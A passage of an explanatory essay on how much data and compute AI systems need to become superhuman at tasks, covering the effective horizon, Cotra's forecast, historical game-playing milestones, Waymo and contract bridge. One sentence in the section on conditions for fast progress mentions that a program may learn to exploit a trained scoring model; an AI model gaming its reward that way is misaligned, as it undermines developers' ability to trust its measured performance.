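The compute needed to run the simulator also affects how large the network should be. Hilton and colleagues write the total compute as proportional to (N + Ne) × E, where N is the size of the network, E is the number of environment steps, and Ne is the size of a network that takes as much compute to run as one environment step. If N and Ne are both 10 million parameters, reducing the network to 1 million saves only 45% of the compute per step, and the smaller network will usually need more steps. It is therefore rarely efficient to use a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment. When each sample requires a robot or a patient,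 a larger network is a sensible way to save data, but the savings have a limit. In StarPilot, an infinitely large network was estimated to need about half as many steps as the largest real network to reach that network's final score.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, tried to combine several of these factors into one number. They started with a simple learning procedure:

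1. Try every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. After each sequence, act at random until the end of the episode. Repeat this m times and average the total reward.
3. Keep the first action of the best sequence, and repeat the procedure from the next step.

If there are A possible actions and an episode lasts T steps, the procedure takes T² × A^k × m steps in total. Laidlaw and colleagues write this as

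T² × A^H, where H = k + log_A(m)

The effective horizon is the smallest H that gives the procedure at least an even chance of finding the best behaviour. With three actions, k = 1 and m = 9, H is 1 + 2 = 3. For a 50-step episode, the procedure needs 2,500 × 27 = 67,500 steps in total. A learner that had to try nearly half of all possible action sequences would need about 10^25 steps.

The effective horizon depends on how the task gives rewards. If only one sequence of actions earns anything, H is about as large as T. If every correct action earns a point immediately, H is small. It stays small even if all the points arrive at the end, because a good first action still raises the average total when the rest of the play is random. By this measure, delay is a serious problem only if the learner seldom gets a reward.

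To test the measure, the researchers listed every possible state of 155 short tasks from Atari games, other video games and simple grid worlds. They ran two standard learning algorithms, PPO and DQN (the Atari method), for up to five million steps on each task. The table shows the results for PPO. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the formula put the tasks perfectly in order of difficulty. The typical error is the median factor by which the formula's result differed from the number of steps PPO needed.

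| Formula based on | Rank correlation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion times |
| Number of states | 0.26 | 20 times |
| Steps of reward to consider | 0.69 | 110,000 times |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 times |

The effective horizon also predicted correctly in 86% of tasks whether PPO would find the best behaviour at all. PPO succeeded in 95 of the 155 tasks, so always predicting success would have been right 61% of the time. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74 and the typical error was a factor of 67.

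The effective horizon partly explained how extra rewards changed the amount of data needed. For PPO, its predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual changes, compared with 0.20 for the next-best formula. For DQN, the other formula did better, with a correlation of 0.70 compared with 0.35 for the effective horizon.

In practice, the effective horizon explains data needs better than it forecasts them. Calculating it requires a complete list of the task's states, which is impossible to compile for Go. The theory also covers only tasks without chance, and it doesn't account for a network's ability to apply what it learned in one situation to a similar one. Laidlaw and colleagues couldn't calculate H for seven full-length Atari games, so they could only run the simple procedure on them. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and at least one of them in three others.

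### Cotra's horizon-length assumption

Ajeya Cotra used a different quantity with almost the same name in a 2020 report that forecast when transformative AI, meaning AI with an enormous effect on society, might arrive. The report used the human brain to estimate how large such a system might be, and then estimated its training computation as

F × H × K × P^c

The number of training samples is K × P^c, where P is the number of parameters and K and c are taken from earlier models. Each sample lasts H seconds of the system's experience, and each second takes F units of computation. Doubling H therefore doubles both the data, measured in seconds of experience, and the computation.

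Epoch AI describes H, the effective horizon length, as the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change to the system made it better or worse. The effect of a change can show almost immediately in a model that predicts the next word, but might take months to show in one that manages long projects. Depending on H, the median estimate ranged from about 10^31 to 10^38 operations, a factor of ten million.

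Hilton and colleagues' digit experiment supports part of the assumption, because the data needed grew in proportion to the horizon once the horizon was long enough. But the constant *a* means that a longer horizon adds little at first, and the researchers don't know whether *a* stays important in realistic tasks. If it does, Cotra's formula overestimates how much more data a longer horizon requires. Their experiment also left out the difficulty of finding rare rewards, which could raise the data requirement again. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws*, a forum post about the results, concludes that they could move Cotra's forecast in either direction.

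Some critics doubt that a task has a single horizon. GPT-3 learned by predicting one token at a time, with feedback on every token, yet it acquired skills that take many tokens to use. A defender of the formula can reply that GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens contained more than 100 million passages of 2,048 tokens, the most it could read at once, so it had plenty of samples for tasks of that length.

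Later events haven't tested the assumption directly. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra underestimated the yearly growth in effective computation, which combines spending, chip prices, the length of training runs and better algorithms. That error concerns how much computation developers would have, whereas H affects how much they would need. *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, another forum post, says the idea may be useful as a qualitative guide but is very hard to quantify. It suggests testing the idea by training systems on the same task with different methods, or with rewards that have different horizons.

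## How soon superhuman performance could appear in a new task

Learning curves and horizon formulas can't yet predict when AI would become superhuman at a task nobody has tried it on, but past cases offer a rough guide. The table gives approximate dates for six tasks, where "expert" means at least the strength of a chess master, a professional or a top-ranked player.

| Task | First serious attempt | Expert | Superhuman | Years to expert | Years from expert to superhuman |
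|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 1983 | 1997 or 2006 | 26 | 14 or 23 |
| Go | 1968 | 2015 | 2016 or 2017 | 47 | 1 or 2 |
| Stratego | by 2007 | 2022 | 2025 | at least 15 | 3 |
| Generals.io | about 2017 | 2025 | 2026 | about 8 | 1 |
| Geolocation | 2008 | 2023 | not established | 15 | at least 3 |
| Programming contests | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 | 3 | 1 |

Many of these dates are debatable. The chess machine Belle earned a US master's rating in 1983, but a player rated 2200 would score only about 2% against Garry Kasparov at his 2006 rating of 2851. DeepNash was much closer to the best Stratego players when it ranked third on Gravon in 2022, so the chess programs had to improve more. The starting date for Stratego is the date of a program Vincent de Boer wrote for his master's thesis. Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer in July 2025, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait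 tomber Stratego* (2026), more than a year before the result appeared in *Nature*.

Geolocation took 15 years to reach expert level if the count starts with a program that matched photographs against a large collection, but 7 years if it starts with PlaNet in 2016. Programming contests look fastest partly because the count starts with DeepMind's AlphaCode, which performed about as well as a typical contestant. Researchers had been working on programs that write programs for decades before that.

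### Crossing the human range

AI Impacts, a research organisation that studies the history of technological progress, measured how long programs took to progress from beginner level to the level of the best humans. Its *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a figure of 49 years. The first complete chess program, from 1957, may already have played at beginner level, with a rating of about 800, but the source for that rating is unreliable.

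The study ends the count in 2006, when the top program's rating first exceeded the top human rating, rather than in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Deep Blue won two games of that match, lost one and drew three. An equally strong player would win at least two of three decisive games half the time, so the match alone doesn't establish that Deep Blue was stronger. The 2006 date is also uncertain, because programs and people mostly earned their ratings in separate pools of games.

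For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates more than 30 years, from some time before 1987 to 2017. The dates for Go show how much the answer depends on the starting point:

| Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First Go program, 1968 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, 2017 | 49 years |
| Beginner level, before 1987 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie, 2017 | over 30 years |
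| Weaker than children with a large handicap, 1990s | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | about 20 years |
| First win against a professional, 2015 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, 2016 | about 6 months |
| KataGo's random starting parameters | KataGo passes the best people | about 2 to 7 days |

Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) contrasts the 20 years with the six months. Both are correct, but the longer periods include the time people needed to invent the methods, while KataGo's few days are only the training time of a program whose methods already existed. The time also depends on which people are compared. The range from someone who has just learned Go to a professional who has trained since childhood is much wider than the range among people with equal training, so a program should cross the narrower range sooner.

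Outside board games, the dates are harder to interpret. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that image classifiers went from untrained to trained human level in three years. The untrained level comes from five people who, with five guesses per picture, named 74% to 89% of the pictures correctly. A network passed their median of 81% in 2012. In 2015, another network named 95.5% correctly, compared with 94.9% for the better of two people who had studied the categories. Hardly anyone practises this task, so a person with years of training might have done better.

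*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that the crossing took about 21 years. But the count starts with programs for the original 1998 game and ends with AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II. The endpoint is AlphaStar's win over MaNa, who was about 13th in that year's championship standings, so it marks professional rather than superhuman play.

Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* describes a 1996 program with a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 84%. Eye doctors averaged 82% and 95%. In 2016, Google's program matched or exceeded individual doctors on both measures. Johnson says programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to expert level, although these two programs are 20 years apart.

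Most of these cases took decades. In draughts, about 40 years passed between a program that could challenge a good amateur and one that beat a top player. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* notes that most of its examples are board games and that progress may be faster elsewhere. AI Impacts also collected the examples before general models learned to compete in programming.

### Causes of the acceleration

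Computers have become much cheaper since 1996, when Deep Blue examined about 100 million moves a second on an IBM supercomputer. NPR's *A supercomputer beat a human chess champ 30 years ago* (2026) notes that even phones now run programs stronger than Deep Blue. Chess programs have also improved, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better chips.

Two recent systems took far less computation or money to train than earlier ones, and better algorithms explain much of the difference. KataGo used about a fiftieth as much computation as ELF OpenGo, on the same type of GPU. Ataraxos cost far less to train than DeepNash. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) gives DeepNash's cost at current prices, so a general fall in prices since 2022 can't account for that gap. Ataraxos's newer chips may, however, do more work per dollar.

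Published methods also spread quickly. Straka adapted DeepNash's network for his first Generals.io agent and Ataraxos's for his second. The second agent kept Ataraxos's unusual limit of 0.267 on the size of certain updates.

A faster simulator can make an impractical experiment routine. At top speed, Straka's new Generals.io simulator could produce more steps in an hour than his first one could in a year. Much of the gain came from keeping the whole training process on the GPU. According to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, an early version already ran the game and the network there, but Python code still controlled each step. Compiling the whole sequence into one GPU program made training about ten times as fast in small tests.

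Pretrained models help most when examples are scarce. PIGEON needed far fewer labelled photographs than PlaNet, and the small model that Hugging Face trained made most of its progress with 200 locations.

These causes usually change together, so it's hard to say how much each contributed. Straka's 2025 agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the best hand-written bot, but only about 10% against the best human players. The next agent beat those players in 2026, after he had replaced the simulator, the network and the training procedure. The faster simulator made the other changes practical, but nobody has trained the old network with the new simulator to measure its separate effect.

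### Conditions for fast progress

In most tasks where AI systems quickly reach superhuman performance, a computer can score each attempt, samples are easy to obtain, the rules stay the same, and a pretrained model can supply useful knowledge.

| Task | Automatic scoring | Cheap samples | Stable rules | Useful pretrained start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, Stratego, Generals.io | yes | yes, through self-play | yes | not needed |
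| Programming contests | yes, with test cases | yes, once someone writes the problems | yes | yes |
| Geolocation | yes, by distance | labels are cheap, photographs less so | mostly | yes |
| Driving | partly | only in simulation | vary by place | partly |
| Contract bridge | yes | yes | yes | human games available |

Pretraining and easily generated training data can partly substitute for each other. Go programs start from random play because millions of games are easy to generate. Geolocation programs have to learn facts about real places, so they benefit from the captions and photographs used in pretraining.

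Automatic scoring is hard to replace, because human judges are slow and a program may learn to exploit a trained scoring model. Stable rules matter because each change can make earlier experience less useful. OpenAI Five's developers faced this problem whenever Dota 2 changed.

### Estimating the data for an invented task

Suppose customs inspectors want a program that identifies 40 protected kinds of tree from photographs of cut wood. The task and numbers are invented. The best inspector misidentifies 6% of specimens, so the developers aim for an error rate of 5%.

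The developers first count the labels. Museums hold 60,000 specimens and have photographed each one four times, but the 240,000 photographs provide only 60,000 independent examples. Of the 60,000 specimens, 10,000 have doubtful labels, and the developers set aside another 10,000 for testing, which leaves 40,000 for training.

In a pilot, a network that starts from random parameters has an error of 30% after training on 1,000 specimens and 20% after training on 4,000. If the error follows a power law with no floor, the exponent is

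α = log(30/20) / log(4) ≈ 0.29

To reduce the error from 20% to 5%, the developers need 4^(1/0.29), or about 114, times as many specimens. That is about 460,000, over 11 times what they have. The next table changes one assumption at a time and refits the curve to the pilot where necessary.

| Assumption | Specimens needed |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 460,000 |
| Error at 4,000 specimens is 19% | 230,000 |
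| Error at 4,000 specimens is 21% | 1.1 million |
| Target is 8% because the best inspector is less accurate | 92,000 |
| Pretraining halves the error at every dataset size | 43,000 |
| Floor is 2% | 1.1 million |
| Floor is 4% | 11 million |
| Floor is 5% or more | no number is enough |

If the museums can add 20,000 verified specimens a year, collecting the number in the original estimate would take 21 years. With pretraining, the developers would need only about two more months of collecting. Training might take hours in either case.

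The assumed error floor matters most. With a floor of 4%, the program would still need about 1.5 million specimens even if pretraining halved all the error above the floor. The developers can't tell from the pilot which floor is right. With all 40,000 specimens and no pretraining, the curve with no floor predicts an error of 10.2% and the curve with a 4% floor predicts 11.1%. These predictions are so close that the developers could use all their data and still have only weak evidence about whether the target was possible.

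They could learn more by finding out what causes the error floor. If some species look identical in the photographs, a second view at higher magnification might separate them, as PIGEON improved when it was given views in four directions instead of one. If 4% of the test labels are wrong, even a perfect program would appear to have a 4% error rate. Genetic tests on a few hundred specimens could reveal the mislabeling and would cost much less than collecting millions more.

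### Can a specialised network learn any skill?

Some people in online discussions of AI argue that specialised networks can match any reasoning skill that people spend years mastering, once developers set up the training properly. They point out that these networks can be small. Straka's superhuman Generals.io agent, for example, has 15.4 million parameters, far fewer than a large language model. Supporters of this view suggest that enough specialised systems could cover most human work, but acknowledge that nobody has fully automated defining a new task and training a system for it.

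In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) automated part of the design of game-playing programs by having language models write search programs. Some models revised general search code, while others revised the advice for individual games, such as which moves to consider first. The system tested each change in matches and kept the better programs. When a program consistently beat the current opponent, it became the next opponent. In tests across more than 400 environments, the new search methods did as well as or better than most of 15 established ones.

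Those tests compared search methods and didn't show that the programs could beat human champions. Each game also came with working rules and a way to score the result. Language models can also help write game simulators, but a simulator of a patient or a city needs accurate facts as well as working code.

François Chollet, who created the first ARC test, raised a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that with unlimited training data or built-in knowledge, developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task without making it better at learning other tasks. He therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of the tasks. By this standard, if two programs play equally well and have the same prior knowledge, the one that learned from fewer games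 is more intelligent.

Chollet's argument allows for a superhuman specialist in every task, but it implies that each one may need its own data and training. Success at Go is therefore weak evidence of how soon a program will master an unrelated skill. KataGo, for example, can't identify wood, however well it plays Go. General models complicate this conclusion because they apply knowledge from one task to another. GPT-6 Astra did well on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, although the models in EBR-bench didn't improve with practice.

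Others object that published successes are a biased sample. Suppose ten teams each try to automate a different skill. Three succeed, after one, two and three years, while the other seven are still trying after ten. The published successes took two years on average, but the median for all ten teams is more than ten years. The six tasks at the start of this section have the same bias, because researchers mostly write about tasks that programs eventually learned.

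Failed attempts within a successful project are rarely reported in papers either, according to Straka. His first imitation network learned to do nothing, because so many of the recorded games were between players who had stopped moving. In a later experiment, doubling the weight given to errors in the value estimate completely broke training. Copying the finished design avoids these failures, but anyone starting a new task will probably encounter similar ones.

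A related objection is that building the simulator or scoring system is the hard part, and that the training run looks impressive only because somebody has already done that work. Generals.io supports this, since the new simulator did more than any other change to make the second agent practical. But Generals.io has exact rules that take about a minute to learn and that one student could program, while driving has no such rules.

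### Driving

In 2009, Google started the self-driving project that became Waymo. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo began service in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1, 2026, bringing its driverless taxis to 13 US metropolitan areas. Waymo's paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 a week in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo*.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. The cars drove nearly half their miles without passengers. These figures show that the cars can provide a useful service, but ride counts don't measure whether they drive better than the best human drivers.

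Measuring that takes a long time because serious crashes are rare. The US average is about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. If a company's cars had no fatal crashes, they would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their rate was below this average:

miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.2 / 100,000,000) ≈ 250 million

Waymo adds about 50 million autonomous miles every quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that rate, showing that its cars have fewer deaths per mile than the average driver would take 15 months, even with no deaths. Showing that they have fewer than half as many would take twice as long. Injuries and minor crashes provide evidence sooner, but they are a less direct measure of the worst outcomes. The comparison also has to use similar roads, since city streets and highways have different risks.

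Driving lacks most of the conditions that let AI systems master games quickly. A simulator can generate millions of miles of driving, but its other drivers and pedestrians may not behave like real ones. Road layouts, weather and local customs vary between cities. A score must also balance safety against hesitation, because one based only on crashes would favor a car that never moved. US safety agencies have investigated how Waymo's cars behave around school buses, and in San Francisco, stuck self-driving cars sometimes need help from police or firefighters.

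Driving is still consistent with the specialist view, since Waymo has made great progress and may eventually drive better than any human. But the work has taken 17 years so far, which shows that counting only the time "once training is set up" can leave out most of the time needed.

### Contract bridge

Programs have not clearly beaten the best bridge players. This case is harder to explain because bridge seems to have everything a self-play program needs. The rules are fixed, a computer can deal and score games with very little computation, and many people have recorded their games.

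In bridge, two pairs of players bid to decide how many tricks each side must win, then play the cards. Partners use bids to tell each other about their hands, and they have to explain their agreements to the opposing pair. A program therefore can't invent a private code with a copy of itself, as Ataraxos could in Hanabi.

Bridge programs have long been better at playing the cards than at bidding. *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that GIB, a program by Matt Ginsberg, finished 12th among 35 human experts in a 1998 contest that had no bidding. In 2022 a program from the French company NukkAI outscored world champions, but the AI researcher Noam Brown objected, according to Fortune (2022), that the program didn't bid and that both it and the people played against fixed computer opponents, which are easier to predict than human experts.

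*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024) found no program that consistently beat top players. Researchers still measured progress against WBridge5, which won its first computer championship in 2005. *Set-Based Retrograde Analysis* (2025) described bridge as a game in which AI had made little progress for over 25 years, and Clubic still listed it among the unfinished games in October 2026.

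More human data hasn't solved the problem so far. BBO's *GIB vs Ben vs Humans* compares robots on Bridge Base Online, a large playing site, by having them replay games from human tournaments. One robot, Ben, learned from hundreds of millions of human deals. In a competitive tournament of 1,783 players, the results were:

| Robot | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Big Ben, an improved version of Ben | 55.83% | 407 |
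| Advanced GIB, rules with simulations | 54.22% | 541 |
| Basic GIB, rules | 51.13% | 844 |
| Ben | 51.00% | 852 |

A score of 50% is average, so Ben played about as well as the people in this tournament, as one might expect from imitation. The ranks probably understate how good the best robots are, because each robot's score averages 1,920 deals, while a person played only 16 and could finish near the top through luck. But even a much higher rank in this tournament wouldn't show that a robot could beat world champions.

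In *Has AI solved Bridge (2026)*, a discussion on the site's forum in April, one participant answered "not yet" and suspected that the reason was too little financial interest. This is plausible, since companies have spent far more on Go than on bridge, but more spending might not be enough. The success of Ataraxos's method in dou dizhu shows that inexpensive self-play can handle hidden cards and partners. Bridge also requires players to explain their bids and understand those of unfamiliar opponents. A well-funded attempt at the full game would help show whether these requirements or a lack of effort have held programs back.
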